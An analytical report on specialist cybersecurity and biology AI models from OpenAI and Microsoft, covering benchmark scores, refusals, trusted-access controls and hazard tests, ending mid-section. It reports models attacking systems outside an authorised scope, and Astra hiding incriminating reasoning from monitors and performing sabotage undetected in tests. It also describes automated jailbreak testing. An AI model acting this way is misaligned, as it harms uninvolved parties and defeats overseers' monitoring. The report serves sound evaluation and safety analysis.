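| ExploitBench | Exploit a flaw in a browser component with more defences and less information | Worse, though the gap narrowed with more time |

OpenAI thinks the model scored low on reporting because its reports were shorter and less detailed. That might matter to a security team, but it doesn't make the model a weaker attacker. The ExploitBench result matters more, because the benchmark tests exploitation itself and OpenAI considers it harder than ExploitGym. With the usual limit of 300 turns, Sol scored higher and used fewer tokens (the units of text used to measure a model's output), though doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

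GPT-5.6-Cyber also tended to reason for longer than Sol. OpenAI ran each model at its highest available reasoning level and did not equalise the computation they used. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on other tests may therefore reflect more computation per task, which a user could partly reproduce by letting Sol work longer or try again.

Refusals could also have distorted the ability tests, because OpenAI did not compare GPT-5.6-Cyber with a helpful-only version of Sol. But Sol scored higher on ExploitBench, which consists of writing exploits, so it evidently did not refuse all such work in a test environment.

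Customers had a more favourable impression. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He didn't name the earlier models, so his comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from specialist training and how much from a newer base model. He also said fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum.

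### Was GPT-5.6-Cyber Critical?

Sol was already rated High in cybersecurity, so specialist training would matter under OpenAI's policy only if it raised the model to Critical. OpenAI had reported in Sol's system card that Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. OpenAI tested again before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that this model was also High but not Critical. It said the model had improved on some tasks it was directly trained for, but not by enough to reach Critical.

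OpenAI announced this verdict without the results behind it and promised a system card later. The four published ability tests could not show whether the model reaches the Critical level, because they cover parts of an attack, while that level concerns what a model can do unaided against well-protected systems.

OpenAI's use of the model after training makes the verdict look less obvious. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a database, and more than 400 in the kernel of another operating system. The range of targets resembles the one in the Critical definition.

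There are still good reasons to think the model fell short. OpenAI's researchers chose the targets and validated at least the Chrome findings, and the company does not say how much the model did alone. The two Chrome flaws together defeated one layer of protection, but an attacker would still have been confined to the wider sandbox that isolates the browser from the rest of the computer. The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many the model could turn into complete attacks. The verdict is plausible, but readers could not verify it from the announcement.

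Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next general model. Customers were therefore getting a specialist version of a model that OpenAI already expected to surpass.

### The base model improves

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model built on Astra, on November 5. Astra already had most of what separates GPT-6 Cyber from the previous cybersecurity model, so outside tests of Astra are the best place to start.

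Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in offensive security, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with Sol. Its FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. A model gets an objective that testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or laid out a route to it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
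|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Irregular's difficulty grades are less reliable, because they are based on predictions and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra's gains were smaller on the short tasks, partly because Sol was already close to the maximum score on some of them. On evasion, Astra was hardly any better than Sol, even though Sol had plenty of room to improve.

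Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not shown that it could attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical depends on success against hardened systems, so the two assessments are somewhat at odds. OpenAI's experts got Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system, but neither company's wording makes clear how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

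The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found stronger evidence by testing Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated network with better security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke through in every completed run, and Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests, so the result shows what Astra can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

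### What specialist training added to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the new model "a major leap in security research". OpenAI reported that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two models differ in both their base models and their specialist training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra avoids this problem because the base model is the same. The necessary score appears in PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. A version of Astra with reduced refusals scored 42.4% on the same test:

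| Model | ExploitGym score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, reduced refusals | 42.4% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

Astra had already gained 10.3 of the 16.4 points between the two specialists without the specialist training. The base model probably contributed more than that, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had specialist training of its own. OpenAI says this training raised GPT-5.6-Cyber's ExploitGym score above Sol's, so the gap between Sol and Astra should be larger than 10.3 points.

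The remaining 6.1 points are the best available estimate of what specialist training added on this test. The estimate could be too high if Astra still refused some of the tasks, or if GPT-6 Cyber reasons for longer than its base model, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did. The difference could also be due to chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, each model would need to attempt about 510 tasks for a 6.1-point difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing the results task by task could require fewer.

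OpenAI's ExploitGym scores from June and August are not directly comparable. The updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% in August, yet OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the test. The likely explanation is that OpenAI had built a new internal version of ExploitGym for its August evaluations, with stricter isolation and monitoring.

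On FrontierCyber, by contrast, Astra solved more of Irregular's challenges than GPT-6 Cyber did, according to PyTorchKR's account of the system card. Specialist training produced no visible gain on this test and may have reduced the model's ability. A small difference could be due to chance, but a large general improvement in hacking skill should have put GPT-6 Cyber clearly ahead.

Specialist training may have improved exploit writing without improving the broader search, which could explain the different results on the two tests. ExploitGym provides a known flaw, a description of it and an input that triggers it, so the model can concentrate on writing the exploit. FrontierCyber provides only a target and an objective, so the model also has to work out where to look. GPT-5.6-Cyber's results only partly fit this explanation. It also beat its base model on ExploitGym and lost to it on a harder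 test, but it did better at finding unknown flaws.

PyTorchKR's headline also mentions 948 Linux exploits. The number is a reason to take GPT-6 Cyber seriously, but it can't be attributed to specialist training unless Astra is run on the same search with the same computing budget. An automated search can produce a large total by running for a long time, and the total alone wouldn't show a modest advantage per attempt.

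### Staying within authorised scope

A company that hires someone to attack its systems agrees with them beforehand which systems they may attack. Attacking any others may be illegal and could damage a business that never agreed to the test. An AI agent doing this work therefore needs to stay within the agreed scope, even when attacking a system outside it would be an easier way to reach its goal.

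OpenAI made this a selling point of GPT-6 Cyber, and Riley (2026) put it in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. The emphasis followed several failures that summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory, including Sol, had gone beyond the scope of a routine evaluation on simulated networks.

GPT-6 Cyber is supposed to accept a request to attack an authorised machine but leave neighbouring machines alone. Whether it stays within that scope is separate from its ability and its refusal rate. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Cyber attacked services outside the task's scope in 0.07% of runs, GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, and Astra in none. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Cyber's rate without the safety instructions it adds when customers use the model.

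As with ExploitGym, the new specialist's gains over its predecessor include improvements in its base model. The violation rate fell by a factor of almost 80 between the two specialists, but Astra had no recorded violations before it was specialised. At most, the specialist training largely preserved Astra's good conduct while making the model more permissive. That is still an achievement, because training a model to comply with more requests for attacks could easily make it careless about their targets.

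The percentages are not enough to determine whether the training made conduct slightly worse. A rate of 0.07% could mean one violation in about 1,430 runs. If Astra had none in the same number of runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. OpenAI would need many more runs, or tests with stronger temptations, to distinguish the two models.

Even a low violation rate produces some violations over many runs. If a security firm started 10,000 runs a month and the test's rates applied to its work, it should expect about seven violations from GPT-6 Cyber, compared with about 550 from GPT-5.6-Cyber. Seven unauthorised attacks could cause serious trouble for the firm, so it would still need to block the agent's access to other networks.

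The real rate could be higher or lower than in the test. Most jobs may offer less temptation than OpenAI's scenarios, while a few may involve ambiguous instructions or systems shared with other companies. Results also depend on the version of the test. On September 22, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's scores on the new versions.

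### Trusted access in place of refusals

A refusal depends on what a user asks for, and trusted access depends on who is asking. OpenAI combines the two in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, which since August has had two tiers above ordinary access:

| Access | Automatic filters on requests | The model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | On | Those of the general model |
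| Daybreak Blue | Adjusted for defensive work | Those of the general model |
| Daybreak Red | Adjusted for advanced security work | Greatly reduced by specialist training |

OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware and check that repairs worked. Red is for organisations and individuals that also need to develop exploits or test systems by attacking them. OpenAI restricted the ordinary version of Astra to reviewing and repairing code after tests showed how well it could develop exploits, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). A customer moving from ordinary access to GPT-6 Cyber would therefore gain far more than the 6.1 points that specialist training added on ExploitGym.

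OpenAI compensates for the missing refusals by checking customers' identities, restricting how they may use the models, requiring them to attest that their work is authorised, and monitoring their activity. Since September 1 it has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must by default list the network addresses they will connect from. Someone who stole a customer's credentials would then also need access to that customer's network.

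OpenAI has also restricted access more tightly as its models have improved. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Daybreak Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and that only a small number could use it at launch because of fears that malicious users could carry out far more powerful attacks with it. The model also costs twice as much as Astra, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, but this would do little to deter a criminal group that expected to make millions from an attack.

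These controls should work well against anonymous criminals and people who want to experiment with hacking. They also give OpenAI someone to hold responsible. An approved security company that misuses the model risks its reputation, its access and perhaps prosecution, while an attacker who gets past a refusal with a clever prompt can open another account after a ban.

They are weaker against a dishonest employee at an approved company, whose requests may look exactly like authorised work. OpenAI can verify that the company exists and that the employee works there, but it usually can't tell from a request whether a target's owner has consented. In May, OpenAI still blocked some requests from defenders with trusted access, including requests for help with stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. The more of these blocks a specialist model removes, the more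 OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to notice abuse.

Monitoring also has limits. Some customers arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data, which would make later investigation difficult. To use GPT-6 Cyber, they have to turn on a feature called Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check for misuse. But even good monitoring may detect misuse only after the model has produced a working exploit, and OpenAI can't recall a file the user has already copied.

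Vetting customers also doesn't prevent mistakes by the model. GPT-6 Cyber can attack something else even when an honest engineer gives it an authorised task. OpenAI monitors its models for such behaviour, partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. In adversarial tests, however, OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected when testers asked it to. It was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, but a specialist model built on Astra may have inherited its ability to avoid detection.

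OpenAI therefore advises customers to run its security models in isolated environments without access to the open internet or sensitive systems, to specify which systems and actions are authorised, and to have a separate automatic reviewer check risky actions before they happen. These precautions limit the damage if a model goes beyond what it was authorised to do, whatever the reason. However, customers have to put them in place, and OpenAI only "strongly encouraged" users of its coding tool to switch on the automatic reviewer. Microsoft chose a more cautious design for its own security model.

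### After the base model is Critical

Before testing, it was unclear whether GPT-5.6-Cyber would reach the Critical threshold, because its base model was below the threshold and specialist training might have raised it above. The result for GPT-6 Cyber was almost certain in advance because its base model, Astra, was already Critical. Specialist training would have had to damage Astra's hacking ability badly to bring the new model below the threshold.

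OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so Astra's classification would have been the same whether specialist training had doubled its ability or added nothing. The label still triggers safeguards during development. A sensible policy would presume that any fine-tuned version of a Critical model is also Critical, and apply those safeguards from the first day of training.

A capability evaluation can't establish whether GPT-6 Cyber is safe to release. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on refusals and restricted functions, but GPT-6 Cyber refuses less and opens some of those functions to approved customers. Its release is therefore safe only if vetting, monitoring and the remaining blocks can provide the protection that refusals provided for Astra. To check this, testers could try to get approved with false documents, misuse an approved account without being noticed, or steal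 one. OpenAI could then report how often they succeeded and how quickly it stopped them.

Capability gain over the base model would still be worth measuring, because a large gain could make the existing controls inadequate. The tests must leave room for improvement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't detect further gains. The Elite challenges in FrontierCyber do leave room, since neither Astra nor Sol solved any of them. If a specialised model began to solve them, OpenAI would have good reason to reconsider who could use it, even if its classification had not changed.

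Such tests can become outdated quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December 1, AISI had reported that both the original Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model, had beaten the hardest network it had built. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with the original Astra is still the right way to measure what specialist training added, but GPT-6 Cyber's marginal risk now has to be measured against newer models too.

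## Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash: what the model card shows

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released on July 27, 2026, was the first security model Microsoft trained in-house, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). Microsoft set it to err on the side of caution, whereas OpenAI trained its security models to refuse less than the general models they came from. Customers can use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that scans code for flaws and helps repair them.

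Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* model card (2026) describes a wider range of tests than most fine-tuned models undergo. But Microsoft publishes few of the results, and none of the published ones shows how much hacking ability the security training added.

### From coding assistant to security specialist

Microsoft made MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by fine-tuning MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding assistant it had released in GitHub Copilot on June 2. The fine-tuned model has 137 billion parameters, but each token passes through a selected part of the network that uses only 5 billion of them. This makes the model cheap to run over large amounts of code.

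The base model was already good at programming for its size. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) reports that the model solved 71.6% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. On Terminal Bench 2, which tests work at a command line, it scored 54.8% and Haiku scored 41.6%. Attackers need both skills, so the base model could probably do some hacking before any security training.

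Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists the training tasks the company added, which cover preparing code repositories, scanning them for vulnerabilities, writing proofs of concept and repairing flaws. Microsoft also trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments where it could run code and see the result. A proof of concept is an input that shows a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. Defenders use it to rule out false alarms, and attackers use it as the first step towards an exploit. Microsoft says it trained the model for defensive work and not for offensive work such as deploying malware, but writing a proof of concept is the same task in both.

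### Four rounds of testing

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, first ran benchmarks on a network isolated from the internet. These covered writing malware, finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits, and long tasks that require planning. Microsoft does not publish results by these categories, although the public benchmarks in the model card test some of the same skills.

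An automated system then tried to get past the model's safeguards, using more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations. It invented attacks, adapted them and judged whether they had worked. Microsoft doesn't say how many did. Even a 0.1% success rate would mean about a thousand successful jailbreaks, so the size of the test doesn't show how well the safeguards held.

Microsoft's security experts also tested the model by hand, trying to draw out its ability to act alone, use tools and reason through long tasks. They then placed it in workflows that resembled real security work, with people involved throughout, and looked for ways to combine several of its outputs into something more dangerous. This is one of the more useful parts of the assessment because tests that score one reply at a time would miss such combinations, but Microsoft reports no findings from it.

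An independent third party also assessed the model and reported "no critical-severity findings". Microsoft doesn't name the tester or describe its method, so readers can't tell how long the work took or whether the tester could switch off the safeguards. The quoted phrase also doesn't rule out findings one step below critical. METR's review of gpt-oss was narrower in some ways, but METR identified itself as the reviewer and published what it had asked OpenAI to do.

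The outside assessment matters more than usual here because the Red Team wasn't fully separate from the developers. It worked closely with them to decide how cautious the model should be, then tested the result. Such cooperation can help fix problems early, but it also means the team was partly checking its own work.

### The scores and the missing baseline

Microsoft tested the model by itself on four public benchmarks, giving it only simple access to a command line:

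| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Threat intelligence | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Malware analysis | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The full process of automated security work | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 on all three parts |

The zeros on ExploitGym could mean that the model can't write such exploits or that it refuses to. Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, which includes safety training, and gives no scores for a version without it. The model could plausibly be unable to write them, since even OpenAI's specialist models fail more than half of ExploitGym's tasks. But the safeguards are also meant to apply when a request resembles an attack, as a request for a working exploit does. Microsoft could help distinguish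 between the two explanations by counting the refusals in the transcripts.

CVEBench gives the clearest evidence of offensive ability. The model scored 0.314, which suggests that it succeeded at almost a third of the attacks, so its safety training did not fully prevent it from exploiting software.

Microsoft gives no CVEBench score for the base model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, so it is unknown how much of that ability came from the security training. The base model's card lists three security tests, CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo, but gives no scores for them.

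The base model's score on CVEBench would affect how much the restrictions on the specialist accomplish. If the base model scored 0.30, the security training would have added almost nothing on this test, and Microsoft would be restricting an ability that Copilot users might already have, subject to that service's filters. If it scored 0.05, the training would have produced most of the ability, and the restrictions would be limiting access to something new.

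### Scoring nothing alone and helping a larger system

The model did far better as part of MDASH. Microsoft tested the whole system on CyberGym, a benchmark with more than 1,500 tasks, each requiring an input that triggers a known flaw. Microsoft reports that the score rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when MAI-Cyber-1-Flash replaced 80% of the models in MDASH. The system therefore solved about 110 more tasks and had about two-thirds fewer failures.

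Part of the explanation is that CyberGym requires only a proof of concept, while ExploitGym requires a working exploit. A model can be good at making a program crash without being able to take control of it.

MDASH divides its work among more than 100 specialised agents running on several models, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say that the new model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the hardest 10%. They say this combination costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best, which used three OpenAI models.

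An invented example shows how a cheap model could help produce exploits it can't write itself. A program has 1,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A large model can turn half the flaws it finds into exploits, but the budget allows it to read only 100 files. If it picks them at random, on average it will find one flaw and produce half an exploit. A small model, which costs a twentieth as much per file, reads all 1,000 and passes on the 50 most suspicious, including eight of the ten with flaws. The large model reads those 50 with the rest of the budget and produces four exploits. Adding the small model yields eight times as many exploits for the same cost, though the small model would score zero on a test of writing exploits.

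Testing a model alone can therefore understate what it would add to an attack. Microsoft acknowledges on the card that the model may support higher scores on the other benchmarks inside MDASH, but does not give those scores. A criminal who obtained the model could pair it with a strong open-weight model instead of using MDASH. Microsoft could estimate how much MAI-Cyber-1-Flash contributes to exploit writing by running MDASH on ExploitGym with and without it, keeping the other models and the budget the same, and comparing the scores.

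The system's score has the opposite problem, since it credits MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with work done by GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking with safeguards for High capability, so MDASH would include a model with strong hacking abilities even if the small model added nothing. Microsoft also says it optimised the model and MDASH together, so some of the improvement may have come from changes to the surrounding system.

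Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. At launch, Microsoft advertised a lead of 12 points over Anthropic's Mythos, as reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. On August 13, Suleyman and Gallot updated their announcement to explain that there were several ways to count a success:

| What counts as success | MDASH score |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program | 96% |
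| At least one of the submitted inputs triggers a known flaw in the test | 90.4% |
| The single input the system chooses to submit triggers a known flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft didn't say which method produced the earlier 88.4%. The gain was about 7.6 points if it was the first method, but only 2 points if it was the second. The loosest count still helps in assessing danger, because a crash caused by a previously unknown flaw would be more useful to an attacker than one that reproduces a flaw from the test.

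### Training the model to forget

If security training weakens a model's refusals, restoring them does not remove the model's dangerous knowledge. Microsoft says it also trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash "to forget content" that could help with harm unrelated to cyber defence, such as developing weapons, other kinds of violence, self-harm and endangering children.

Researchers call this machine unlearning. One common method is to train a model on hazardous text with the usual goal reversed, so that it becomes less likely to reproduce the text. The model is also trained on ordinary material to protect its other abilities. Microsoft doesn't explain which method it used, and it may be using "forget" loosely to describe stronger refusal training.

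Unlearning suits a specialist model well. A code scanner has no use for virology, whereas a general assistant that forgot it would be worse at helping medical students. But the scanner can't find vulnerabilities without understanding how attackers exploit them, so it has to keep that knowledge. Unlearning can therefore reduce the number of ways the model might do harm, but it won't make the model less able to hack.

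Microsoft reports no test of whether the unlearning worked. It could test the model before and after unlearning on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Microsoft already uses in its Azure rankings. If the unlearning worked, scores on those questions should fall towards the level of guessing while the cybersecurity score stays about the same. Microsoft could then train the model briefly on a small amount of related text and test it again. If the scores jumped back up, that would mean the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

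That second test matters less for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash than for an open-weight model, because customers can't retrain it. Shallow forgetting would still be a weakness if someone stole the model or found a prompt that brought the knowledge back.

### When Microsoft's own policy requires a test

Since February 2026, Microsoft's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Governance Framework, has required the company to assess a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as training the base model. If the base model comes from another company and the computing power used to train it is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

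Few specialist models will cross that threshold. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and its predecessors were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens in total. If each token took about the same compute to process, the security training would have needed more than 3 trillion tokens to cross it. The Kent researchers improved their models' security knowledge with about 55,000 examples, each used ten times. Assuming 500 tokens per example, that is about 275 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate its own attempts, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

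Even a model that crossed the threshold would not be tested for hacking first. The framework starts by measuring general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and only models with frontier-level results go on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft says many of its models are built for speed and efficiency and don't need that degree of scrutiny. This makes sense for a cheap general assistant, but a small model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities could avoid the deeper assessment because its general reasoning is unremarkable, even if it had become very good at the capability Microsoft was worried about. Microsoft intends to test for dangerous capabilities more directly as evaluations improve.

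Under the framework, Microsoft also repeats a model's full assessment if significant fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability, however little computing power the fine-tuning used. That would be a better rule for specialist models if it did not depend on an earlier assessment. The card for MAI-Code-1-Flash mentions no such assessment.

The Red Team therefore seems to have done more than the fine-tuning rule required, unless the model came under the framework for another reason, such as a law on frontier models. Microsoft should say which of these is true, because the framework commits it to publishing a model's risk level, and the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card doesn't include one.

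The published scores couldn't establish that level anyway. The framework bases a model's initial rating on its ability before safeguards, and calls for serious elicitation, with methods such as extra fine-tuning or a team of agents. But the card's scores come from a model with its safety training in place, and it worked alone for every result except CyberGym. Microsoft's High level for cyberattacks also depends on how much the model helps a person of low to medium skill carry out a highly disruptive attack. The Red Team's realistic scenarios involved people, but Microsoft describes no comparison group working without the model.

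### Caution and restricted access

Microsoft argues that security models with reduced safeguards are more likely to be misused or to cause harm by accident. It started with strict safeguards because MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was its first model for this kind of work. These safeguards may interrupt a defender whose request is ambiguous, lacks context or looks like an attack. Microsoft says it may relax them after further testing.

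Relaxing the model's safeguards could immediately make the published scores obsolete. If some of the zeros on ExploitGym were refusals, the model could start writing exploits without further training in hacking. Tests of a helpful-only version would have helped Microsoft judge how far it could safely relax the safeguards.

Microsoft restricts access more tightly than OpenAI does in its programme for defenders. It reviews and approves each customer, offers the model only as a private preview, and permits only defensive work in MDASH. The system runs code in isolated environments with no internet access, which also reduces the risk that the model will attack somebody else's computers by mistake. OpenAI advises customers to arrange such isolation themselves.

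An approved customer could still misuse MDASH by scanning other people's software. Open-source code is available to everyone, and a list of its unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker who could write the exploits without help. The zeros on ExploitGym offer no reassurance about this kind of misuse, and the CyberGym result is more relevant to it.

Microsoft will automatically replace the model with a successor for eligible MDASH customers from mid-December, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026). Microsoft reports that the successor, announced on November 17, scored 40.4% on WebExploitBench, against 38.4% for another security model. On a newer version of CyberGym, Microsoft excluded 92 of the 905 tasks from its results because they overlapped with the training data. The WebExploitBench score can't be compared with the older model's 0.314 on CVEBench, so running both models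 on the same exploit tests before the switch would show whether the successor is better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

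## GPT-Rosalind-6: testing a life-sciences model

Microsoft could try to remove biology knowledge from a code scanner because finding software flaws doesn't require it, but a drug-discovery model needs most of that knowledge, including much that could help someone cause harm. OpenAI offers approved organisations such a model, called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI announced the first version on April 16 in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and replaced it with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated October 30, covers the newest version.

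Judging by its name, GPT-Rosalind-6 appears to come from a GPT-6 generation base model, as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came from GPT-5.5. Both versions went through tests of useful and potentially hazardous research skills, and four of the hazard tests are the same. The June model illustrates how OpenAI makes a specialised model and what the company concludes from the test results.

### What the training changed

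OpenAI made the June model by training GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. Outside biology, the model has about the same abilities as GPT-5.5 and the same safety training.

GPT-Rosalind-6 should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But a virologist and an attacker posing as one can ask the same sophisticated question, so these refusals mainly stop people who reveal their intent. OpenAI therefore calls trusted access the model's primary safeguard.

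The change in refusals was large by design. The gains in ability were mostly small, judging by the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Predict how molecules will behave as drugs, improve them and plan how to make them | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench | Analyse realistic genomics data from start to finish | 20.4% | 21.6% |
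| LabWorkBench | Connect changes in a laboratory procedure with changes in the result | 55.8% | 63.2% |

The specialist also used fewer tokens on all three tests, including 31% fewer on GeneBench. That saving may matter more to a customer than the 1.2-point gain in accuracy, which could easily be chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, a gain that small would be statistically significant only with about 8,800 tasks per model, which is probably far more than a test of long research projects contains. The 7.4-point gain on LabWorkBench would need only about 340 tasks per model.

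A fourth test, LifeSciBench, uses tasks from working researchers in six areas, including weighing evidence and designing experiments, and outside experts judge the answers. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind led on it.

### The hazard tests

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 six tests in the biological and chemical category of its policy. OpenAI reports that the specialist did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on all but one:

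| Test | What the model has to do | Specialist compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, given the failed result | Same or better |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find subtler errors in procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not online | Same or better |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn by doing the work or knowing those who do | Same or better |
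| Virology troubleshooting | Choose all the likely causes of a failed virology experiment, and the fixes | Worse |
| Protein binding | Find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target | Same or better |
| DNA design | Design DNA that attracts particular gene-regulating proteins | Same or better |

Any refusals left in GPT-5.5's results would flatter the specialist.

The lower virology score fits OpenAI's statement that the training data was not specifically about virology or creating biological threats. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer, and it beat the specialist on the tests closest to those subjects. Extra computation therefore helped more with virology than the specialist training did. An attacker who could get around GPT-5.5 Pro's safeguards would have little reason to seek out the specialist for that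 kind of help.

The protein and DNA tests are more unusual because OpenAI published the scores at which it would become concerned. In the protein test, the five candidates are closely similar and a standard prediction tool rates them all as likely binders, so the model has to recognise something the tool misses. Laboratory experiments have established the right answer, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

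OpenAI set its level of concern at 50%, reasoning that errors compound over a long project. Suppose a project has five steps and fails if any step fails. With a 20% chance of success at each step, the project would succeed about three times in 10,000. At 50% per step, it would succeed about 3% of the time, and at 80%, about a third of the time. A modest improvement can therefore matter a great deal once a model is fairly reliable. However, this calculation assumes that nobody can repeat a failed step, when a patient researcher often can.

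For DNA design, OpenAI compared the model with Ledidi, a free design program, on 550 problems. OpenAI would have been concerned if the model's designs had beaten Ledidi's at least 80% of the time, and the model fell well short of that. This comparison is a small measurement of marginal risk, because anyone can already download Ledidi. It is weaker evidence about uplift, since a chatbot that designs worse DNA than Ledidi could still help someone who doesn't know that Ledidi exists or how to run it.

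For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the first four tests and replaced the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four others:

- **AAV capsid packaging prediction.** AAV is a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, and the capsid is its protein shell.
- **SHP2 protein function prediction.** SHP2 is a human protein that cancer researchers try to block with drugs.
- **A coronavirus–ACE2 cell-entry screen.** ACE2 is the protein on human cells to which the virus that causes COVID-19 attaches.
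- **Phage–plasmid co-evolution.** Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main genome.

The new tests focus more on viruses, which makes sense because biosecurity researchers often worry about them. But readers can't track progress between versions on the two tests for which OpenAI had named a level of concern.

### One skill on two lists

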